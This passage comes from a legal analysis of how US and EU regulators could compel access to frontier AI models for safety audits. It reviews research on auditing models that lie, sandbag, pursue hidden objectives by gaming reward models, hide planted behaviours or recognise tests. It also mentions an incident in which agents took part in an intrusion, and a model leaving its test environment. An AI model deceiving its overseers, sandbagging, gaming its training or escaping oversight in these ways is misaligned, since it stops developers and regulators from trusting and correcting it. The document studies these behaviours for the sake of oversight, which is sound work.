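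The Defense Production Act may offer a broader basis. This Korean War-era law lets the president obtain information and inspect property to support national defence. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future administration could argue that a model is "property" and that testing it is an inspection, but it would have to connect the tests to the Act's defence purposes. This part of the Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

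An agency can also get continuing oversight through a settlement. In 2019, Facebook agreed to let an independent assessor review its privacy practices for 20 years. An AI developer might similarly accept regular model tests to end an FTC case. If the developer refused to settle, the FTC would have to prove a violation and write a precise order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to improve its data security because the order did not say clearly enough what the laboratory had to do.

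These arguments are fairly strong for a single test tied to a suspected deception, but much weaker for permanent access to every new model. None of these powers clearly provides for such access, and the settlement route requires either the developer's consent or a proven violation.

The FRONTIER Act would supply most of what is missing, since it authorises continuing access and limits that access to what an assessment reasonably needs. It would still be open to one constitutional challenge, because it sets out no procedure for taking a dispute over access to a judge before daily penalties begin to accrue. A developer could compare itself to the Los Angeles hotel owners, who had to comply before they could object. Congress could fix this by suspending the penalties while a judge considers the objection.

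## How much access does a risk evaluation need?

A regulator that wants to inspect a model's internals may have to explain to a court why less access would not be enough. Recent experiments suggest that the access a regulator needs depends on what it wants to find out. Officials can measure whether a model treats two groups differently through queries alone, if they send enough of them. They can usually detect a lie more reliably if they also see one layer of the model's internal computations. Nobody has shown that any level of access is enough to rule out that a model has a hidden aim.

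### Three simulated audits

The most direct evidence comes from Goyal and colleagues, who simulated three kinds of audit in November 2026. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could inspect, how much data it could collect by sending queries, and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a small neural network that the researchers trained on examples with known answers, and they used a bigger network to represent more computing power.

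At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the raw scores behind that answer. Higher levels added the model's internal layers (the successive stages of its computation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must work out | The gap between a model's average results for two groups | Whether the developer has passed off an answer to some other input as the real one | Whether a language model is lying in a given reply |
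| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 example replies per model |
| Size of the auditor | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

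For fairness, data and computing power mattered most. If a lending model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. More queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditor was large enough to use them. A larger auditor reduced it by 2 to 10 points, but seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which anyone who can query the model can see.

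Access mattered much more for detecting swapped answers. For example, a lender whose model rejects an applicant might show the auditor the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it accepted. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it sent. Seeing the model's raw score improved detection by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

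To test lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which a hidden instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. With 3,000 examples and no view of the model's internal layers, it scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 examples and a view of one layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and one layer it scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

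The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Auditors who saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which extra examples could make up for the missing layers.

The auditors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. Auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.67 on these lies, compared with 0.99 on the kinds they had trained on. On one kind of lie, the auditors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra examples often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned details specific to the lies they trained on. A regulator therefore couldn't promise a court that access to a model's internal layers would reveal lies nobody had anticipated.

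A developer's lawyers would point out other limits of the study. The classifiers in the first two audits had only five inputs each, so they are a poor guide to a frontier model. The language models were much larger, but their lies came from a benchmark, and the researchers' charts show the best of 64 runs. "Computing power" meant the size of the auditor, which reveals little about the hardware needed to test a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning or access to training data or weights. A regulator could cite their results to support a demand for activations, but not for a copy of the weights.

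### Trading queries for access

Goyal and colleagues conclude that one resource can sometimes replace another, and both developers and regulators could use this finding in court. A developer could argue that regulators who want to measure a fairness gap should send more queries instead of looking inside the model. If regulators wanted to detect lies, the developer could offer them access to one layer of the model and refuse the rest.

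The regulator could answer that more examples or queries often can't replace access. In the lie detection audit, thirty times as many examples didn't, on average, make up for one missing layer. In the swapped answers audit, no number of queries helped an auditor that saw only yes or no.

A developer could also weaken its case against deeper access by limiting resources that can substitute for it, such as testing time. Charnock and colleagues point out that access to output probabilities can partly compensate for a short evaluation. If a developer allowed only one week of testing, officials could argue that this made deeper access necessary.

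Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. They argue that evaluators will struggle to find it by querying the model, even with its full training dataset, because they can't try every possible trigger.

It is hard to prove that an exchange would fail for a particular model. To measure the trade-offs, Goyal and colleagues needed every level of access and the correct answers to every audit question. A regulator facing a new model has neither, and the differences between Mistral and the other models show that results from one model may not apply to another. If a court required proof that less access would fail on the developer's own model, the regulator could need the disputed access to produce it. Without that access, the regulator would have to rely on experiments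 with similar models, or start with less access and record what it could not find out.

### Searching for hidden aims

The best-known evidence for deep access is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, even when this made the model's answers worse. For example, the model might add chocolate to a recipe because it had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

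Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues note that access to the weights and training data allowed a team to succeed where the team limited to ordinary queries failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts.

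The game provides only limited support for a demand for weights. It involved four teams and one model, and success came with access to both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two was responsible. A developer could offer a searchable copy of the training data and argue that officials don't need the weights.

In another 2025 game, auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

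Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained the models not to admit to them. The agent could chat with a model and, in most tests, use one other tool. It won if any of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

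With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58%, and none of them used the model's internals. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. One made the tested model continue plain text, another made it write the user's next message, and another made it continue an answer whose opening words the auditor had chosen.

Tools that did look inside the model helped less. On one of the easier groups of models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Sometimes a tool pointed to the right subject, but the agent failed to work out what the model was doing.

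A developer would probably cite this study against a demand for internal access. The regulator could reply that even the black-box tools that performed best need a special interface from the developer, because ordinary chat services don't let users remove the chat format or write the start of the model's answer.

The regulator could also cite a contrary result from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), in which five standard black-box techniques never detected a model's secret loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it served.

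All these experiments used flaws that researchers had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a flaw into a model changes a small part of it and may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops naturally would. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that a tool's success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

No published experiment appears to compare black-box and white-box audits on a frontier model with a known hidden flaw. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's own examination of Mythos Preview, which found signs of test recognition far more often in the model's activations than in its written reasoning.

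### Edited models and discarded versions

Inspecting a finished model may not show how the developer chose it. Chou and colleagues edited lending models in ways that would pass document checks and black-box tests. They also studied a trick that needs no editing, in which a developer trains many reasonable models and keeps the one that gives the answer it wants.

Those checks would miss this trick too. With the training data and code, auditors could detect an edit, because the code would either show the change or produce the original model. They would still miss the selective choice, because the disclosed code does produce the chosen model. Chou and colleagues say that to detect this choice, auditors would also need a plan the developer had registered before training.

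A frontier developer could similarly test 20 versions of a model and report only the safest-looking result. A complete log of training runs and tests might reveal the other 19, which would give a regulator a specific reason to request it. The evidence for this is indirect. Chou and colleagues showed by experiment that these manipulations work on small models, but they used reasoning rather than real audits to determine what auditors would catch.

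### Proposed access levels

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues have since proposed three levels of access for evaluations of dangerous capabilities:

- **Access Level 1** is for minor updates and low-risk models. Evaluators query the model but also get earlier versions, a version without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch off filters. The developer describes its safeguards and gives brief assurances about its own tests.
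- **Access Level 2** is for models with significantly greater abilities. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, see output probabilities, control how it chooses words, and see how the safety filters respond. The developer explains its testing methods in detail.
- **Access Level 3** is for step-changes in ability, especially when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. Evaluators can also read and change activations and test the filters separately. The developer provides full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

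Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at the third. Charnock and colleagues believe their levels match the standards in the EU's Code of Practice, which refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. On that reading, Level 1 is the minimum for a frontier model under the Code. They think developers could clearly provide Level 2 access today, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with white-box access.

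A regulator could use these levels to show that it had matched its demand to the risk. They are weaker evidence that a particular evaluation would fail with less access, because Charnock and colleagues based them on existing research, expert discussions and the Code rather than on measurements of how often evaluators succeed at each level.

Even Level 1 gives evaluators much more access than the public gets. A developer that offered officials an ordinary customer account and called it "black-box access" would not meet Level 1.

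### What evaluators get voluntarily

Government testers have sometimes received unusually detailed access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety filters and told them how the filters worked and what weaknesses were known. But developers can also refuse. In September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

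The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how much evaluators depend on a developer's choices, even when the developer cooperates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 285 records of what individual agents had done, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they asked about the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a broader set of 1,196 records. The extra visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

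The researchers also needed a lot of computing power, because many of the records were millions of tokens long. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use and raised their rate limit tenfold. They still couldn't read everything, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had given a misleading picture of the records.

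OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how far the agents had penetrated its systems. They could request data but not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, and OpenAI limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning they could quote. They couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

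METR praised OpenAI's cooperation and stated that, apart from the removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that some of its judgement calls in drafting reflected a concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. A regulator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about this, and could set its own questions and ask for the full records at the start.

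Developers have since begun to offer longer arrangements. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Control over the findings is also in dispute. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, evaluators and researchers call for full editorial control and for developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over publication. Evaluators who accept this might see everything they need and still be unable to tell the public what they found.

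### Matching access to the question

The table below lists the least access known, or reasonably thought, to help answer each question. None of the experiments shows that officials need their own copy of a model's weights, because none compared having a copy with having equally deep access on the developer's servers.

| Risk question | Least access known to help | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
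| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box access with enough queries | Good for small classifiers (Goyal and colleagues); not tested on frontier models |
| Can the model perform a dangerous task? | Black-box access with filters off and a version without safety training | One success proves the ability; repeated failures don't disprove it |
| How often would it do something rare and harmful? | Output probabilities, or a very large number of queries | Sound statistical argument (Charnock and colleagues); no direct comparison on a frontier model |
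| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning, possibly with activations | Black-box access failed in one game; **evidence missing** that any access can rule this out |
| Is a particular reply a lie? | The text alone for a rough answer; one internal layer for a better one | Good for familiar lies on four language models; poor for unfamiliar lies |
| Does the model behave well only because it recognises a test? | Activations | One developer's examination of its own model; **evidence missing** from independent tests |
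| Does the model have a hidden aim? | Black-box access with control of the raw text format finds some; weights and training data together found one that ordinary queries missed | Mixed results on planted behaviours (Sheshadri and colleagues); **evidence missing** for natural ones |
| Did the developer report the model's real answers? | Raw scores, preferably with internal layers | Moderate results on small classifiers only |
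| Did the developer edit the model or pick a convenient version? | Training data and code for an edit; a plan registered in advance for a selective choice | Reasoning supported by tests on small models (Chou and colleagues) |
| What did agents do during an incident? | Near-complete records of their actions and messages, with enough computing power to analyse them | One investigation (METR), which left out causes in training |
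| Did training hide a warning sign? | Probably training logs and earlier versions of the model | **Evidence missing**: no experiment compares audits with and without them |
| Do safeguards cover all internal uses of the model? | Probably access to the hosting infrastructure | **Evidence missing**: no experiment compares this with documents alone |

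## On what grounds could a developer refuse, and what would a court do?

Even if a regulator asks for no more access than it needs to answer its question, a developer could object that the material is a trade secret, would incriminate the company, came from its lawyers, contains personal data or sits on servers outside Europe. Under EU law, each of these objections can protect some documents or change how officials handle them, but none is likely to justify refusing a whole demand. No court appears to have considered any of them in a case about a frontier model, so these predictions rest on cases from other fields.

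A developer can also sue the Commission, but it normally has to comply while it waits for a judgment.

### Trade secrets

The developer's best argument is that a leaked trade secret permanently loses its value. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to guard it. Model weights that a developer keeps on well-protected servers would probably qualify.

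But the Directive is mainly about spies, rivals and former employees. According to a European Parliament summary, it leaves intact any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) similarly argues that Article 78 of the AI Act limits what authorities may pass on but does not cancel the developer's duty to disclose information to them. Nor can a developer settle the matter by declaring its information secret, as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case shows.

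Margoni and King also warn that developers may label any dataset or working method as confidential, but note that national courts routinely reject vague claims, such as that "all company information" is secret. Their article is mostly about the public summary of training data. They doubt that a huge collection of public web pages is a trade secret, although the developer's method for choosing the pages might be.

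Claiming secrecy therefore gives a developer more influence over how the European Commission handles information than over whether the Commission gets it. Under the 2026 regulation on evaluations, once proceedings are open, the Commission can make a developer justify its confidentiality claims document by document. If the developer doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim and plans to disclose the material, the developer has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

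A developer has more reason to worry about an investigation of one of its rivals, because the Commission must normally show the rival's outside lawyers and technical experts every document on the file without redactions, including documents from other companies. These advisers can't share what they read with the rival, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. Even so, a developer could reasonably ask officials to test its model on its servers and put only the results on the file.

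Some trade agreements seem to offer a stronger objection. The EU's agreements with Japan and the UK bar either side from requiring access to source code owned by the other side's companies. Governments wrote such clauses mainly to stop countries from demanding code as a condition of entering their markets, and included exceptions for regulators. The EU–UK agreement exempts competition authorities, courts, and regulators that protect the safety of users online. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets a regulator demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

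Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could argue that an evaluation for biological weapons risks has little to do with online safety. But companies can't rely on the EU–UK agreement directly in EU courts, so the British government would have to take up the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic have an even weaker case, because the EU does not appear to have such an agreement with the United States. Weights also probably don't count as source code, since no programmer writes them.

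### Self-incrimination

Companies have only a narrow right not to incriminate themselves. In the leading case, *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemicals company, of joining a plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but can't force a company to give answers that amount to admitting one. Orkem therefore had to answer factual questions about meetings between producers, but not questions that assumed it had taken steps to fix prices.

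The AI Office could usually avoid this problem by requesting facts rather than admissions of wrongdoing. For example, it could request the results of every test in which the model left its test environment. If it instead asked why the developer failed to assess this risk properly, the developer could not answer without admitting the failure.

Individuals have a wider right to silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial markets regulator had fined a man for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if the answers could expose them to a penalty that is criminal in nature, and it distinguished this rule from the one for companies. The right would rarely matter under the AI Act, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers rather than their employees. It could matter to an engineer who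 also faced a criminal investigation, for example after an AI agent broke into another company's computers.

Running a test is harder to classify than answering a question. A developer could argue that a test creates new evidence against the company, perhaps using its own engineers, whereas a document already exists.

The most useful authority is *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that the right against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as breath and blood samples. A driver who blows into a breathalyser produces new evidence but doesn't confess to anything. Similarly, a model's tendency to help with a cyberattack exists before anyone tests for it. A fault in a model is not necessarily a breach of the AI Act either, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic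 risks, not to build faultless models.

A court would therefore probably allow a compulsory test. The developer could still refuse to write a report admitting that the result proved an infringement.

### Legal privilege

EU law protects a company's confidential communications with a lawyer only if the lawyer is not its employee. In 2003, Commission officials inspecting the chemicals company Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros copied two emails between a manager and one of Akzo's in-house lawyers. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the emails were not protected. It reasoned that an in-house lawyer is less independent than an outside one, even if, like Akzo's, the lawyer belongs to a national bar.

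The outside lawyer must also have the right to practise in the European Economic Area. US law generally protects advice from both in-house lawyers and American law firms, so an email from a developer's general counsel in San Francisco could be privileged in a Californian court but not in a Commission investigation.

Safety reports are a harder case. After an incident, a developer might hire a European law firm to run the internal investigation and have its own engineers write their report for the lawyers. It could then claim privilege over the report, citing the General Court's 2007 judgment in Akzo, which accepted that a company's preparatory documents can be privileged if it wrote them exclusively to seek legal advice for its defence.

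Few engineering reports would pass that test, since the developer would presumably also use the report to fix the problem. Logs and test results don't become privileged because a lawyer has a copy. A developer that must document its testing and report serious incidents under the AI Act can't escape those duties by giving its only record to a law firm.

A lawyer's own analysis of whether the company broke the law would remain protected. In a 2024 case about a Luxembourg law firm that had refused to give tax authorities information about its advice to a client, the Court of Justice held that the EU Charter protects legal advice in any field of law. A developer may be able to use this ruling to also protect advice it received before any investigation began. The 2026 regulation doesn't mention legal privilege or the right against self-incrimination, but the Commission still has to respect both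 as general principles of EU law.

### Personal data

Data protection law rarely gives a developer grounds to refuse a demand outright, because the GDPR allows a company to hand over personal data when the law requires it. As in the Latvian tax case, a data protection objection is stronger against the scope of a demand, for example when a regulator asks for millions of users' conversations.

A developer could ask for a virtual data room like Meta's to protect employees' private messages, although Meta's covered only sensitive documents unrelated to its business.

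### Weights and records outside Europe

In April 2024 the Commission spent four days inspecting the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. It acted under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers companies that receive financial support from governments outside the EU. Officials asked for the mailboxes of several Chinese employees. Nuctech's European subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China and that handing them over could break Chinese law.

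Two Nuctech companies sued to annul the European Commission's inspection decision and asked the court to suspend the demands in the meantime. In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the General Court of the European Union refused the suspension. He reasoned that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU to find out whether their conduct breaks EU law and affects the EU market. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to store their records outside the EU.

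The president also found gaps in Nuctech's evidence. The subsidiaries had not explained why they couldn't reach the emails, for example from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They had not shown that any mailbox contained state secrets, or that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission and been refused. In any case, the president said, judges must assess the Commission's decision under EU law, not Chinese law.

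In March 2025, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice also refused to suspend the demands on Nuctech. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), he treated possible Chinese fines as financial harm and considered the other threats, including criminal penalties, too uncertain or poorly supported.

Neither ruling decided whether the demands were lawful. The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. Nuctech is challenging the inspection decision and the subsequent demands, including those for 21 mailboxes. *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), by VBB, the law firm representing Nuctech, explains that much depends on whether emails stored in China are "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", as the regulation requires. The court does not appear to have ruled as of 6 December 2026.

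On 15 May, before the judgment, China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU's measures improper and ordered that "no organization or individual may implement or assist in implementing" them, as translated in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. It issued a similar order in August over the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026).

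A Chinese AI developer with such an order could point to an actual prohibition, whereas Nuctech could only describe a risk. The order would make it easier to prove that compliance would cause serious harm, but it would help less in showing that the Commission's demand was unlawful. The General Court's president reasoned that a company that chooses to do business in the EU can't, in principle, rely on another country's rules to escape EU law.

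American developers could face a similar conflict if the US government required a licence to send a model's weights abroad. The Commerce Department has already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In light of Nuctech, a developer in this position should apply for the licence and keep proof of any refusal. It should also offer the Commission another way to get what it needs, such as testing the model on US servers, which would avoid exporting the weights. US officials might still object to the testing.

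These developers would have a weaker case than Nuctech in one respect. The Commission asked Nuctech's subsidiaries for files that their parent company held. Under the AI Act, it asks the developer itself, which could hardly claim to lack access to its own model. Simmons & Simmons expects the final Nuctech judgment to influence how far the Commission can go in demanding data held abroad under other laws, including AI law.

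### Bringing a case

A developer can ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it. Another company, such as a cloud provider that hosts the model, would have to show that the decision affects it directly and individually, which is difficult.

The Commission's act must also be binding for a developer to challenge it. A developer could challenge an access decision, but probably not a "simple request for information" like those the Commission sent in August 2026. An ordinary request under Article 91 falls between the two. The Act doesn't call it a decision, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine, so judges would have good reason to review it.

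The developer has two months from the day it is notified of an access decision to challenge it in court, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If it misses this deadline, the decision becomes final. The deadline for suing over the 2026 regulation itself has passed, but a developer that challenges an access decision in time can still argue that the rule behind it, such as the rule on employee-level access, is unlawful.

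Suing doesn't suspend the duty to comply, because EU judges presume that the Commission's acts are lawful. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the judges also explored whether Nuctech could separately challenge the follow-up demands for its mailboxes. Their answer could matter a great deal for AI evaluations, because the Commission might obtain general access first and ask for particular systems or records later.

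### Asking the court to suspend a demand

To avoid complying in the meantime, the developer has to ask the president of the General Court for interim relief. It must satisfy three conditions:

- **A plausible case.** At least one of its arguments must appear well founded at first sight, or raise a legal question that needs fuller examination.
- **Urgency.** Without a suspension, the developer would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
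- **The balance of interests.** The developer's interest in a suspension must outweigh the public interest in applying the decision at once.

The first developer to challenge an access decision could probably meet the first condition, since no court has decided whether the Commission may demand weights or employee-level access. The developer would still have to set out its arguments properly. Nuctech gave three of its five arguments, including the one about privacy, only one sentence each, and the president refused to consider them.

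Urgency is usually the bigger obstacle. A company can claim damages later, so financial loss rarely makes a case urgent unless it threatens the company's survival or would seriously reduce its market share. A big developer would find it hard to show that a few weeks of testing on its own servers would do either.

An order to hand over a copy of the weights would be different, because nobody could reliably undo a leak. In February 2025 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice suspended a duty to reveal who had negotiated the EU's purchases of Covid-19 vaccines, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission's obligation to disclose identities of team that negotiated advance purchase* (2025). IEU Monitoring (2025) reproduces the court's explanation that disclosure would probably cause irreparable harm and make the appeal largely pointless. The Commission itself asked for that suspension,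 so it would be awkward for it to tell a developer that irreversible disclosure didn't matter.

The comparison is limited because the vaccine case was about revealing names to outsiders, whereas Commission officials have a duty to keep a developer's secrets. The developer would need evidence that a leak was likely, such as known weaknesses in the system where the Commission planned to store the weights. It might also need a stronger legal argument than companies usually have when an authority plans to release their documents. In *DLF Beet Seed ApS and United Beet Seeds v European Chemicals Agency* (2025), the General Court's president found no plausible case for stopping the agency from giving a third party documents about two seed companies.

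In Nuctech's case, the president gave priority to effective investigations when weighing the interests. A judge might hesitate more over model weights, because a leak could endanger the public as well as the developer. The most likely result is a compromise like the one in the Meta case, in which officials get access under conditions that a judge has approved.

### How closely judges would look

In the main case, judges would check for themselves whether the Commission had a legal basis and gave adequate reasons, but would be more cautious about overruling it on technical questions. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), about a merger the Commission had blocked, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in complex economic assessments. It held that judges must still check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it supports the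 conclusion.

If the Court took the same approach to AI, it would ask whether the Commission had considered the relevant research and any alternative the developer had offered, but it wouldn't decide whether reading activations is the best way to detect deception. It could annul all or part of the decision but couldn't substitute its own. The Commission could then issue a new decision with narrower demands or fuller reasons.

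If the judges annulled an access decision, the Commission could not use the test results against the developer. But EU law doesn't exclude all improperly obtained evidence. In *Goldfish v Commission* (2016), a shrimp trader had secretly recorded phone calls with competitors, and the General Court let the Commission use the recordings because the Commission had found them in a lawful inspection. By the same logic, the Commission might be able to use a leaked safety report if its officials had played no part in the leak.

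After an annulment, officials would also still know what they had seen. If an unlawful test revealed that a model could help make a pathogen, the Commission would probably look for a lawful reason to test the model again. The developer could cite Deutsche Bahn's victory to challenge the new test if the Commission's only reason for it was the unlawful one.

### Who gains from the delay?

EU court cases move much more slowly than AI development. Apple challenged a September 2023 decision that made it a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, and the General Court dismissed its case in July 2026. Apple could still appeal, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Nuctech has waited two and a half years for a first judgment, and Meta's dispute has lasted more than six years. By contrast, Anthropic released new versions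 of its Opus model in May, August and November 2025.

The General Court can rule faster. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, challenged a similar gatekeeper decision under an expedited procedure and got a judgment eight months after it sued. Even that could be too long for a dispute about access to one model.

If a developer complies while it sues, delay favours the Commission, because the developer might win its case long after officials have finished testing the model. *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech told the judges it had handed over data "under duress". By then the Commission had already moved to an in-depth investigation.

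If the developer refuses, the delay probably works in its favour. The Commission must follow a separate procedure to fine it, and may have no power to add daily penalties. The Commission did have that power over Nuctech, which is one reason Nuctech's behaviour may be a poor guide to what an AI developer would do. Meanwhile the model goes out of date, and the Commission loses the chance to use test results to warn the public before or soon after release.

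The Commission has some protection against this tactic. It normally has five years to impose a fine, but the 2026 regulation pauses that period while a challenge to its decision is before the court, so a developer can't avoid a fine by litigating until time runs out. The regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of an infringement. A developer could dispute that power too, because the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't appear to mention interim measures.

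## Would demands for weights, training logs or interpretability access survive?

Most demands to use a frontier model on its developer's servers, and targeted requests for training records, would probably survive a challenge in the EU courts. A demand for a copy of the weights or an order to build new research tools would probably fail.

These forecasts rest on analogy, with little legal scholarship to support them. Christoph wrote in May 2026 that the AI Office's powers had received "surprisingly little detailed analysis". Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) launched the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's general-purpose AI rules. The commentary began with the chapter on developers' duties, and the Commission's powers are in a later chapter. Its general editor said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit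 of more than one reasonable interpretation".

### How strict would judges be?

Developers have a good argument for strict review, based partly on Article 78, which lets authorities request only "strictly necessary" data. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, argued in its comments on the draft regulation that this rule makes access to a model a last resort. It also thinks officials should prefer programming interfaces to the "further" means in Article 92, which expose more secrets.

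The Commission's procedure gives judges another reason to be strict. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that a developer facing a fine gets no oral hearing and no independent hearing officer, although both are standard in competition cases (BSA, 2026). The final regulation still provides for neither. If the Commission's internal checks are weaker than usual, the court's review matters more.

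The best argument for deference is that judges know less about AI testing than officials do. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, say regulators have some discretion when proportionality depends on a complex assessment that a court couldn't do better in hindsight. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. Their article is about evaluations that developers must run, not about access for officials.

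The Commission can also compare its powers to investigate systemic risk with the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities can see those systems' source code only in limited circumstances, as *Rule of Thumb* (2026) notes. Article 74 requires them to show that they need the code and that they have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. Article 92 sets no such test for the Commission, which can argue that lawmakers left it out on purpose.

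Mougan and colleagues cite *Technische Universität München* (1991) in support of discretion, but the case also helps developers. A German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused because it thought a European one would do. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" in technical matters, but struck down the refusal because the Commission's experts lacked the relevant scientific knowledge and the Commission had neither heard the university nor given adequate reasons. The AI Office has few safety specialists, so it could lose a similar case if it couldn't show that someone qualified had chosen the form of access.

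A court would probably defer to the Commission on which test is likely to work, because judges are poorly placed to decide whether reading a model's activations works better than asking it questions. It would probably be much stricter about anything irreversible, since judges can easily understand that a leaked file can't be taken back.

### Weights

"Access to model weights" could mean running experiments through the developer's interface, working with the weights in a secure room, or taking a copy off-site.

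#### Through the developer's interface

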